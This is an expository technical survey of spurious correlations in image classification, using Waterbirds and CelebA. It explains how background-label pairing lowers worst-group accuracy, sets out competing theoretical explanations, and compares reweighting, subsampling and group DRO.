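| 50% | about 557 | 91.9% |
| 95% | about 56 | 73.8% |
| 100% | 0 | 38.4% |

The architecture, pretraining, image sources and class imbalance were the same throughout, which suggests that the pairing caused the differences. Worst-group accuracy fell by 18.1 points when the pairing rose from 50% to 95%, and by another 35.4 points when it rose from 95% to 100%.

The table has only three points, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes between them. Accuracy might decline steadily between 50% and 95%, or it might stay level until 90% and then drop. The table also doesn't show how many exceptions it takes to raise accuracy from 38.4% to 73.8%, which is what someone collecting data would most like to know. It gives no spread across training runs either. The 73.8% is nearly 14 points above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured on nominally the same mixture, and that difference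 is not much smaller than the 18.1-point fall. The fall is still more believable than that comparison suggests, because one team trained all three networks in the same way.

The 38.4% is above the 0% that a classifier using only the background would score, even though the background matched the label in every image in that training set. Pretraining probably accounts for some of the difference. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a smaller network, without pretraining, on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. But a digit is also an easier cue than scenery, so the two results don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

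### Three quantities behind one group size

The number of waterbirds on land in a training set is

$$n = N \cdot \beta \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

where N is the total number of images, β the proportion that are waterbirds, and α the proportion of waterbirds on water. For Waterbirds this is 4,795 × 0.232 × 0.05, or about 56. Halving N would leave 28 of them. So would halving β, or raising α to 97.5%. Yet halving N leaves all the proportions alone, halving β makes waterbirds rarer on every background, and raising α makes the background a better predictor. Kirichenko and colleagues changed α, and n changed with it.

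### The effect of the pairing when data are unlimited

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, analyse a simple model in which a small n can't be the problem, because the classifier is the best possible one for the training mixture. Each image supplies two noisy signals, one about the bird and one about the background. The classifier adds them up, giving the background a weight τ relative to the bird. If the classes are equally common and both signals have the same separability m (a measure of how easy they are to read), accuracy on a minority group is

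$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{m}\,(1-\tau)}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The weight τ is whatever maximises average accuracy on the training mixture. It is 0 when half the backgrounds match and rises to 1 when all of them do. Solving their equations with m = 2, the value they use for illustration, gives these accuracies.

| Matching backgrounds in training | Majority groups | Minority groups |
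|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 80% | 95.6% | 85.3% |
| 90% | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| 95% | 97.3% | 70.9% |
| 99% | 97.7% | 55.8% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 50.0% |

Minority accuracy falls by 21 points between 50% and 95% even though the model always has enough examples, so the proportions alone can produce a gap. The decline begins well before the pairing becomes extreme. This fits *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), which found that networks trained on skin-lesion images picked up spurious correlations even when the training bias was low. The decline also gets steeper towards 100%, as in the ResNet-50 experiment. Some of the figures are close to the measured ones only because m happens to be set to 2.

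### What 343 mixtures look like

Pan and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on 343 mixtures of a rebuilt Waterbirds. They varied the pairing within each class and the balance between the classes independently, giving each of the three seven values from 12.5% to 87.5%. They scored each network by the plain mean of its four group accuracies. (They call this "adjusted accuracy", but it isn't the adjusted average of Sagawa and colleagues.)

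The equal mixture scored 95.3%, and the best tenth of the mixtures scored between 95.9% and 96.6%. Picking the best of 343 single runs favours mixtures that scored well by chance, so Pan and colleagues repeated top-scoring mixtures with three random seeds and got means from 95.4% to 96.5%. The groups therefore don't have to be exactly equal, and some unequal mixtures may be about a percentage point better.

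This gives no reassurance about Waterbirds, because the grid stops at 87.5% pairing, well short of the 95% in Waterbirds. The smallest possible group in the grid is 12.5% of 12.5%, or 1.6% of the images, compared with 1.2% for waterbirds on land. The simple model also predicts fairly mild losses over the range the runs cover.

### Are 28 images too few?

A smaller experiment in the same paper starts from a much more skewed mixture of 9,000 images, with 28 in the rarest group. Pan and colleagues tried removing images from the other groups and also tried copying images from the rare ones. In the table, A and B are the two backgrounds.

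| Training set | Rare class on A | Rare class on B | Common class on A | Common class on B | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,124 | 28 | 6,404 | 1,444 | 37.6% |
| Copied until equal | 6,404 | 6,404 | 6,404 | 6,404 | 36.6% |
| Cut unequally | 190 | 28 | 209 | 27 | 84.8% |

Discarding 95% of the images raised worst-group accuracy by 47 points, even though the rarest group still had only 28 images. So 28 images were enough for a pretrained ResNet-50 to do well on that group. Copying those images more than 200 times each did not change worst-group accuracy, as one would expect if the network had memorised them.

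The last row has about seven times as many images on background A as on B. But the two classes are almost equally common on each background, 190 to 209 on A and 28 to 27 on B, so the background barely predicts the label. In the original set, the rare class made up 15% of the images on A and 2% of those on B. Removing images both evened out the classes and weakened the correlation, so we can't tell from this experiment which change had the larger effect.

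(Pan and colleagues also cut every group to 28 images, and report a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% with a mean of 77.7%. A mean can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so at least one of these is wrong.)

CelebA gives rougher evidence in the same direction. Its smallest group has 25 times as many training images as the smallest group in Waterbirds but makes up a slightly smaller share of the training set, and the converged ResNet-50 was less accurate on CelebA's worst group than on Waterbirds'. This evidence is weak because the tasks differ.

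### When the number of images does matter

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, came to a different answer. They modelled the error on a group g as

$$\text{error}_g \approx \frac{a_g}{n_g^{\,p_g}} + \frac{b_g}{n^{\,q_g}} + c_g$$

The first term depends on the group's own number of images, n_g, and the second on the total, n. The other letters are constants that can differ between groups. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to runs in which both numbers varied. In one task, a ResNet-18 classified whether the subject of a picture moves by air or by land, and the two groups were animals and vehicles. The second term was practically zero, so the fitted error for animals is about 14% with 1,000 animal pictures and 5% with 10,000, regardless of how many vehicles there are. They warn against taking the individual parameters too literally, since quite different values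 can fit the same data.

The disagreement with the 28-image experiment is probably only apparent. In that experiment, half the animals and half the vehicles fly, so knowing that a picture shows an animal doesn't help predict the label. Extra vehicles don't help much with animals, but they don't teach the network a misleading rule either. On Waterbirds, every extra landbird on land strengthens the connection between land and "landbird".

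Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of unequal groups with synthetic data. They fixed the training set at 3,000 examples and varied the proportion in the majority groups. With equal groups, the largest models had the lowest worst-group error. With 90% of examples in the majority groups, the largest models misclassified about 55% of the worst group, while the best small model misclassified 28.5%. When they replaced the spurious signal with noise without changing the group sizes, large models again did best. In these tests, then, unequal group sizes made large models worse than small ones only when the data contained a spurious signal. The models were simple classifiers trained with extra weight on rare groups, so the percentages don't carry over to ERM on a ResNet-50.

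Group size may matter little even for groups that look important. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned models on training sets of constant size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the fine-tuning data included none from that source. Across the real datasets, the fitted change in accuracy as a group's share went from 0% to 100% ranged from zero to about 14 points. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted the effect.

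Sensitivity did correlate with how far apart the groups lay in the pretrained model's features. Water and forest presumably lie far apart in a ResNet-50's features, so Waterbirds would be among the sensitive cases, but Alloula and colleagues did not test it. They also defined their groups by one attribute, such as age, rather than by a pairing of label and background.

### How much is due to unequal classes?

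Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set, which pushes a network somewhat towards predicting "landbird" for ambiguous images, whatever the background. In the 50% version of Kirichenko and colleagues, which had the same class imbalance but an uninformative background, worst-group accuracy was 91.9%. The total error in that group was therefore 8.1%, so class imbalance alone can't explain the 26.2% error at 95% pairing. In the simple model of Pan and colleagues, class imbalance also has a smaller effect than background pairing. With m = 2, an uninformative background and 23% waterbirds, worst-group accuracy is 83.9%, about 8 points below the figure for equal classes, whereas 95% pairing with equal classes lowers it by 21 points.

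Background reliance and class imbalance could still make each other worse, since a waterbird on land has a misleading background and also belongs to the rarer class. Balancing the classes removes only the second problem. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for spurious correlations, includes correlations that damage generalisation even though the classes are perfectly balanced among the groups.

The interaction affects which additional images are most useful to collect. Pan and colleagues started from three skewed versions of Waterbirds and changed the group proportions step by step, either straight towards equal groups or in the direction their model predicted would raise mean group accuracy fastest. After 15 steps, worst-group accuracy averaged over three seeds was 84.2% with the model's guidance and 79.7% with plain balancing from the first starting version, 73.2% and 65.8% from the second,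 and 90.5% and 88.4% from the third.

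## Why does minimising average loss lead to reliance on backgrounds?

In the Waterbirds training set, the background alone is a good predictor of the label. Land backgrounds appear with 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, a ratio of 62 to 1. Water backgrounds appear with 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. A model can lower its average loss by using these odds, which is the simplest reason why a model trained by empirical risk minimisation would rely on backgrounds.

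The correlation between background and label can't fully explain this reliance, though. A ResNet-50 trained to convergence classifies almost every training image correctly in every group, including those where the background doesn't match the label. It could have done that by learning to recognise birds, and theories disagree about why it relies on backgrounds instead.

### The odds against a waterbird on land

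Assume that, within each class, the bird's appearance is independent of the background. This is reasonable for a dataset whose makers pasted the birds onto their backgrounds. Bayes' rule then gives the odds for an image with a land background:

$$\frac{P(\text{waterbird}\mid\text{bird, land})}{P(\text{landbird}\mid\text{bird, land})}=\frac{P(\text{bird}\mid\text{waterbird})}{P(\text{bird}\mid\text{landbird})}\times\frac{56}{3{,}498}$$

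The first fraction on the right is the evidence from the bird. This evidence must favour "waterbird" by more than 62 to 1 for a waterbird on land to be classified correctly, but it only has to favour "landbird" by more than 5.7 to 1 for a landbird on water.

The two thresholds differ because the classes are unequal in size. The background changes the odds by a factor of about 19 in favour of the class it usually appears with, since 95% of each class has its usual background and 5% doesn't. There are also 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird. On land, both factors favour "landbird", giving odds of 62 to 1. On water, they oppose each other, leaving odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of "waterbird". Waterbirds on land should therefore be the worst group, and Sagawa and colleagues found the highest test error in that group for models large enough to fit the whole training set.

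To see how this affects accuracy, suppose the evidence from the bird is a single number, normally distributed with the same spread in both classes. Suppose also that this evidence would give 95% accuracy if the classes were balanced and the background uninformative. The table compares the most accurate classifier that ignores the background with the most accurate one that uses it, both tuned to the Waterbirds training proportions.

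| Group | Bird only | Bird and background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 97.8% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 90.0% | 65.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Average, training proportions | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| Average, Waterbirds test set | 96.0% | 90.7% |

As long as new images combine classes and backgrounds in the same proportions as the training set, using the background is optimal and removes about two thirds of the errors. It becomes harmful when those proportions change. On the Waterbirds test set, where half of each class is on each background, the classifier that uses the background does more than five points worse than the one that ignores it.

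The 95% is an assumption, but the results are fairly close to the measured ones. The ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues trained with uninformative backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 90.0% in the middle column. The odds mainly reduce accuracy on birds that are hard to recognise. If the bird alone allowed 99.9% accuracy instead of 95%, the classifier using both bird and background would classify 99.2% of waterbirds on land correctly.

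A similar conflict appears in linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that the penalty with the lowest test loss on the training distribution lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning the penalty for average loss therefore produces more of this reliance than a slightly weaker penalty would.

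When every training image has the usual background, the odds from the background become infinite and no evidence from the bird can outweigh them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses this extreme case for normally distributed data and finds that the pairings absent from training typically become the worst groups. However, a ResNet-50 trained this way had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% rather than zero, so networks don't follow the odds exactly.

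### How a network can fit the exceptions without learning the bird

A network that memorises a rare image classifies it using details found only in that image, such as a particular arrangement of branches. The loss on the image is then almost zero, so further training on it does little to teach the network to recognise the bird.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect in a simulation. Each example has a core feature, a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time in training, and, in one version, random noise unique to that example. The spurious feature is made larger than the core feature so that the model will fit it sooner.

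Without the noise, the model first used the spurious feature, which classified the majority examples correctly. To fit the minority examples, it had to shift weight to the core feature, and it then classified new minority examples correctly. With the noise, the model used the noise to fit the minority training examples. Training loss still reached zero, but the model never shifted to the core feature and failed on new minority examples. Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers with many noise features and a vanishingly small weight penalty.

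They conclude that spurious correlations lead to poor generalisation when combined with memorisation, but not always on their own. The ResNet-50 results on Waterbirds suggest that poor generalisation doesn't require memorisation. With a strong weight penalty, the network failed to fit most of the training images of waterbirds on land, yet its worst-group test accuracy was far lower than that of the network that fitted them all. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes almost no penalty, but it does mean that memorisation explains only why a network that can fit every exception still misclassifies new ones.

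### Do larger models rely more on the background?

If memorisation is part of the problem, models that can memorise more might have lower worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in 2020 by varying model size. Most of their experiments used reweighting, which counts rare groups more heavily so that all groups contribute equally to the loss. They call a model overparameterised when it is much larger than it needs to be to fit every training example.

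For CelebA, they trained ten-layer ResNets (ResNet-10) with widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the examples in its worst training group and 25.6% in its worst test group. As width increased, the training error fell to zero, but the worst-group test error rose above 60%.

For Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed, passed its features through a random layer whose size they varied, and trained only a linear classifier on the result. With 90 random features, the worst-group test error was 26.6%. Among models large enough to reach zero training error, the lowest such error was 42.4%. Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

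When Sagawa and colleagues removed the reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds, so the earlier results don't show that larger models are worse under ERM. The smaller models did well only when the loss gave the rare groups extra weight. They were too small to memorise those groups, and reweighting increased the loss for misclassifying them.

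Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, used ERM to train ResNets and other architectures to convergence, varying depth and width, with and without pretraining. Larger models did not have worse worst-group accuracy in any of these settings. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. On CelebA, size made little difference.

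The improvement on Waterbirds occurred only with pretraining. Larger networks trained from scratch did no better than smaller ones. One possible reason is that a larger pretrained network extracts clearer evidence from the bird, which would more often outweigh the evidence from the background. Pham and colleagues leave the role of pretraining to future work. Sagawa and colleagues found that overparameterisation worsened the effect of spurious correlations under reweighting, a condition that the common summary of their result omits.

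### When relying on the background requires less memorising

In the synthetic experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, two properties of the data made large reweighted models worse than small ones. One was the unequal size of the groups. The other was how clearly the spurious feature could be read compared with the core feature, which they measured by

$$r=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}$$

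where σ² is the variance of the noise in each feature. A high r means that the background is easier to read than the bird. They varied r by changing only the noise in the spurious feature. Small models outperformed large ones only when r was at least 1, and raising r further hardly changed the small models' worst-group error.

Their explanation is that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. A classifier that uses only the background has to memorise the images where the background is misleading, and Waterbirds has 240 of these in its training set. A classifier that uses only the bird has to memorise the images where it misreads the bird. If it misread 16% of images, as happens in their linear model when the core feature has a noise variance of 1, it would have to memorise about 760, so relying on the background would require less memorisation.

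The linear model makes this exact. Each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. When N is very large, each example's noise is nearly at right angles to that of every other example. A classifier can therefore add weight along one example's noise and fix that example without affecting the rest. Each such fix makes the weights larger. Among classifiers that fit all the data, logistic regression with a vanishing penalty picks the one with the smallest weights. Sagawa and colleagues show that the squared size of the weights is bounded as follows:

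$$\|w_{\text{background}}\|^2\le \gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},\qquad \|w_{\text{bird}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here n is the number of training examples, n_min the number in the minority groups, σ²_noise the strength of the noise features, and the γs are constants. The weight norm the classifier needs grows with n_min if it uses the background, but with n if it uses the bird.

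Under the resulting theorem, worst-group error is at least two thirds for a large enough N, and below one quarter for a reweighted model with no noise features. But the theorem applies only to training sets of more than 200,000 examples, because it requires at least 100 minority examples and at most one in every 2,001 examples. In Waterbirds, one image in 20 is in a minority group. The theorem proves that the mechanism can occur, but the simulations, with one minority example in ten, are better evidence that it occurs at realistic proportions.

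### Why discarding images can work when reweighting fails

The same theory explains why subsampling, which discards images until the groups are equal, can beat reweighting. Once a linear classifier can fit all the data, the smallest-weights solution is

$$\min_w \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

with labels y_i of +1 or −1. Each example contributes one condition. Counting an example 62 times repeats its condition 62 times, which changes nothing, so reweighting leads to the same classifier as ERM.

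Discarding examples to balance the groups removes the conditions that favour relying on the background. Cutting every Waterbirds group to 56 images leaves 224 in total. The background is misleading in 112 of these, while a bird cue that fails 16% of the time fails on about 36, so relying on the bird now gives a lower average loss.

On CelebA, a large model trained on subsampled data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained with reweighting, although their average errors were almost the same (11.1% and 11.3%). The theory also fits the later ResNet-50 experiment with 28 rare images, in which discarding common images helped but copying the rare ones didn't.

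Reweighting is exactly equivalent to ERM only for linear classifiers in the limit of infinite training time. If a penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, the weights on the examples matter again.

### Simplicity bias

The background has an advantage because it is easier to read, and it might have another because it is simpler to learn. Gradient-based training tends to find simple rules even when more complex ones would fit as well or better, which is called simplicity bias.

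*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. A feature needs one piece if its positive and negative examples lie on opposite sides of a point, and four if they alternate in five bands.

In their test with real pictures, Shah and colleagues stacked two images. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was a car or a truck, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label. Networks including a ResNet-50 classified the stacked images perfectly. The researchers then shuffled one half at a time among the test images. Shuffling the vehicles had no effect on the outputs, but shuffling the digits left the networks unable to tell the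 classes apart. Yet a network of one of the tested types reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

The stacked images contain no exceptions, so nothing in training penalised the networks for ignoring the vehicles. In an experiment closer to Waterbirds, Shah and colleagues combined a simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy with several complex features that each gave 100%. Small fully connected networks fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples but scored only 94% to 95% on new ones. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50%. The networks had used the simple feature and memorised most of the training examples where it failed, although networks trained without it had learned the complex features perfectly.

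Shah and colleagues also prove that simplicity bias occurs in a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple feature, one three-band feature and noise. They only "hypothesize" that the spurious features in ordinary pictures are the simple ones. Nobody has counted how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate waterbirds from landbirds, or lakes from forests. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition.

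The extreme form of the bias also doesn't match the results for a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. A network that ignored the bird completely would misclassify every bird on the wrong background, but the converged network classified 60% of its worst group correctly.

### Geometric skew, with a small example

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether classifiers would rely on the background even without any of these advantages. They considered tasks where a straight boundary on the core feature separates the classes perfectly, and the background predicts the label correctly only some of the time.

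In the simplest such task, the bird feature is +1 for every waterbird and −1 for every landbird, and the background is +1 for water and −1 for land. The classifier with the smallest weights that fits all four combinations of bird and background gives the background no weight, however often waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land. Real data must therefore have some property, missing from this task, that leads classifiers to rely on the background.

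Some birds are harder to recognise than others, and a large group is likely to contain harder birds than a small one. Suppose the training set contains the images below, where each feature's value is its support for the correct label.

| Training image | Support from bird | Support from background |
|---|---|---|
| Easy bird, usual background | 2 | 1 |
| Hard bird, usual background | 0.5 | 1 |
| Easy bird, unusual background | 2 | −1 |

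The score is a weighted sum of the two columns and must be at least 1 for every image. If the classifier uses only the bird, it needs a weight of 2 to score the hard bird at 1, which gives a squared size of 4. Weights of 0.8 on the bird and 0.6 on the background also satisfy every condition, and they have the smallest possible squared size, 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. With these weights, a hard bird on an unusual background scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier gets it wrong, even though the bird column alone is enough to identify every bird correctly.

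If the training set had contained that image, the smallest solution would have put a weight of 2 on the bird and 0 on the background. The classifier went wrong because the rare group in the training set happened to include only easy birds.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. They measure it by the ratio r of two weight sizes: the size needed to separate the minority examples using only the core features, divided by the size needed to separate all the examples that way. (This r is unrelated to the noise ratio above.) For linear classifiers and a background feature of ±1, they prove that the weight on the background satisfies

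$$1-2\sqrt r\;\le\;w_{\text{background}}\;\le\;\frac1r-1$$

The weight is at least 0.8 when r = 0.01 and at most 0.11 when r = 0.9. They found that, on two standard image datasets, the required size grows with the number of training examples. They don't prove why, but suspect it is because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples.

### Statistical skew and slow correction

Even without a geometric skew, a classifier may rely on the background because training stops too early. In the four-point task, the smallest-weights classifier ignores the background, but gradient descent takes an extremely long time to reach it. At the start, every example has the same loss and contributes equally to the gradient. With 95% pairing, the gradient on the background weight is therefore 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 times the gradient on the bird weight. The background weight grows quickly, and by the time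 the 5% of examples that break the pairing begin to correct it, all the losses are small and so are the corrections.

The equations have an exact solution for the exponential loss, a close relative of cross-entropy. If both weights start at zero, then after time t (the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate)

$$w_{\text{bird}}=\tfrac12\ln\big[(1+1.9t)(1+0.1t)\big],\qquad w_{\text{background}}=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+1.9t}{1+0.1t}$$

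| Time | Weight on bird | Weight on background | Background ÷ bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The background weight levels off at half the logarithm of 19, so changing the background moves the score by ln 19, the log of the 19-to-1 odds in the training counts. The bird weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically. Training a thousand times longer, from time 1,000 to time 1,000,000, roughly halves the background weight relative to the bird weight. The model classifies all four training points correctly at all of these times. But at time 1,000, it would misclassify a new bird on the wrong background if the evidence from the bird were less than 24% as strong as in training.

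Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same logarithmic rate for a wider class of linear problems. To test for statistical skew in a ResNet, they added a coloured line to images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each image appeared both with a line that matched its label and with one that didn't. They duplicated the matching versions until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but a ResNet trained on this skewed set was less robust to changes in the line than one trained on the balanced set.

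This may be consistent with the finding that copying rare images doesn't help, because the two experiments differed in how varied the rare images were. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, every object appeared with both kinds of line, so there was no geometric skew and only the number of copies differed. In the 28-image experiment, copying equalised the counts but left the rare group with only 28 distinct birds. Their lack of variety may therefore have been a bigger problem than their low weight in the loss.

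### Newer theory for networks with a hidden layer

Most of these proofs concern linear classifiers, whose features are fixed in advance. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a one-hidden-layer network that learns its own features. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual method of adjusting weights after each small batch of examples.

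The inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on the core feature, which is whether the first two numbers are equal or different, so neither number predicts the label alone. The third number is the spurious feature and agrees with the label with probability 1 − λ. The remaining numbers are noise. The core feature is harder to learn than the spurious one by construction.

Early in training, the network's weights on both features grow at similar rates, but the spurious feature has a head start that increases with d. Once it dominates, the network classifies the majority examples correctly and confidently. These examples then contribute little to the weight updates, so the weights on the core feature nearly stop growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with roughly as much data as the network would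 need to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent.

The proof requires the share of exceptions, λ, to shrink towards zero as d grows. For a fixed share, they offer simulations and a simplified calculation for one hidden unit. If the core feature is negligible, the margin from the spurious feature settles at

$$\gamma^*=\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

With 5% exceptions this is again ln 19. The core feature then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)γ* and eventually overtakes the spurious one. If the core weight starts at 0.01, overtaking takes about 18 units of time with 5% exceptions, 59 with 1% and 404 with 0.1%. In this model, when exceptions are rare, the network learns the core feature later, but still learns it. In simulations with enough exceptions, the network eventually learned the core feature, mostly in different hidden units from the spurious one, and kept both.

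*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also finds that a network learns the spurious feature faster early in training if that feature is common and stronger than the core feature. Its proof uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network as linear in its weights.

### What has been proved, and where the explanations disagree

| Explanation | Proved for | Tested on image networks |
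|---|---|---|
| Training favours memorising fewer examples (Sagawa and colleagues) | Linear classifiers | ResNet-10 on CelebA; linear classifier on ResNet-18 features for Waterbirds |
| Memorising removes the need for the core feature (Bayat and colleagues) | Linear classifiers | Indirectly, through a training method based on the idea |
| Simplicity bias (Shah and colleagues) | One hidden layer | ResNet-50 and others on digits stacked above vehicles |
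| Geometric and statistical skews (Nagarajan and colleagues) | Linear classifiers | ResNets on CIFAR-10 with coloured lines |
| Spurious feature suppresses the core feature (LaBonte and Muthukumar) | One hidden layer, with exceptions vanishingly rare | Only simulations of the same small network |

Most published comparisons use a pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds, but none of the ResNet tests in the table isolates a mechanism in that setting.

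Nagarajan and colleagues object that the earlier explanations assume an unnecessarily hard task. Sagawa and colleagues assume that the core feature is noisy, and Shah and colleagues assume that it is complex. Nagarajan and colleagues cite Waterbirds as a task whose core feature is fully predictive. The bird does determine the label through its species, but a ResNet-50 trained with uninformative backgrounds still misclassified 8.1% of its worst group, so the features the network extracts from the bird are noisy. Sagawa and colleagues say that their assumption need not always hold, but it seems reasonable for this network. The skews could still add to the problem.

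The theories also disagree about memorisation. Bayat and colleagues give it a central role, but LaBonte and Muthukumar train on fresh examples at every step, so their network has no repeated examples to memorise, and it still fails on the minority when exceptions are rare enough. Evidence from early stopping also suggests that memorisation is not central. On Waterbirds, the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues stopped early did far worse on its worst group than the one they trained to convergence. The network already relied on backgrounds early in training, and it became more accurate on unseen exceptions as it fitted those in the training set.

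The most practically important disagreement is over what the network has learned about the bird by the end of training. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the complex feature had no effect on the output. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with enough exceptions, the network learned both features. If a ResNet-50 resembles the network in those simulations, it may already contain the information needed to classify a waterbird on land, and changing how the last layer weighs that information could be enough to classify the bird correctly.

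## What can training do when every image has a group label?

When every training image has a group label, rare groups can be given more weight than they have under ERM. The simplest methods fix each group's weight before training starts. Group DRO adjusts the weights during training, according to how badly the network is doing on each group.

### Reweighting by inverse frequency

Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by a weight that depends on its group. The usual weight is the inverse of the group's frequency,

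$$w_g=\frac{N}{n_g}$$

where N is the number of training images and n_g the number in group g.

| Group | Training images | Weight | Average draws per image in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 85.6 | 21.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The weights in each group add up to 4,795, so all four groups contribute equally to the loss. Waterbirds account for half the weight on land backgrounds and half on water backgrounds, so the background alone no longer predicts the label.

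The last column describes an equivalent method, which changes how often images are drawn instead of multiplying their losses. Sagawa and colleagues choose a group at random, with equal probability, and then draw an image from it. In a pass of 4,795 draws, each image of a waterbird on land comes up about 21 times.

Both versions only repeat the same 56 birds, which helps little once the network has memorised them. Reweighting therefore needs something to prevent memorisation.

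In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) searched for the best settings for several methods. On Waterbirds, their best reweighted ResNet-50 used the strongest weight penalty in the search and stopped after an average of three passes through the training data, while the best ERM network took 257.

When training stops this early, the network hasn't seen every image in the common groups. Three passes draw about 3,600 images of landbirds on land, with repeats, from a group of 3,498, so they miss about 36% of that group. They draw each image of a waterbird on land about 64 times. Early-stopped reweighting thus discards part of the large groups, as Idrissi and colleagues point out, which makes it similar to subsampling.

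### Subsampling to the smallest group

One option is to cut every group to the size of the smallest and train on the remaining images with ordinary ERM. This leaves 224 (4 × 56) of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, or 4.7%, and 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA images, or 3.4%.

Balancing only the classes would keep far more images than balancing the groups, but it wouldn't remove the link between bird and background. Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. Randomly cutting the landbirds to 1,113 would leave about 1,057 on land and 56 on water, so 95% of each class would still have its usual background. Group labels allow an engineer to remove that link.

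### How the simple methods compare

Idrissi and colleagues trained five networks with each of 50 random combinations of settings for each method. They picked the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so even the methods marked "no" below used group labels for validation. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, with the standard deviation across runs.

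| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 ± 1.0% | 79.7 ± 3.7% |
| Classes subsampled | No | 82.4 ± 1.7% | 79.9 ± 3.3% |
| Classes reweighted | No | 86.1 ± 0.7% | 82.9 ± 2.2% |
| Groups reweighted | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6% | 84.3 ± 1.8% |
| Groups subsampled | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1% | 85.6 ± 2.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4% | 86.9 ± 1.1% |

On these two datasets, a significance test found no difference among the three methods that train with group labels. Group DRO, the most elaborate, had no clear advantage over a method that discards 95% of the data.

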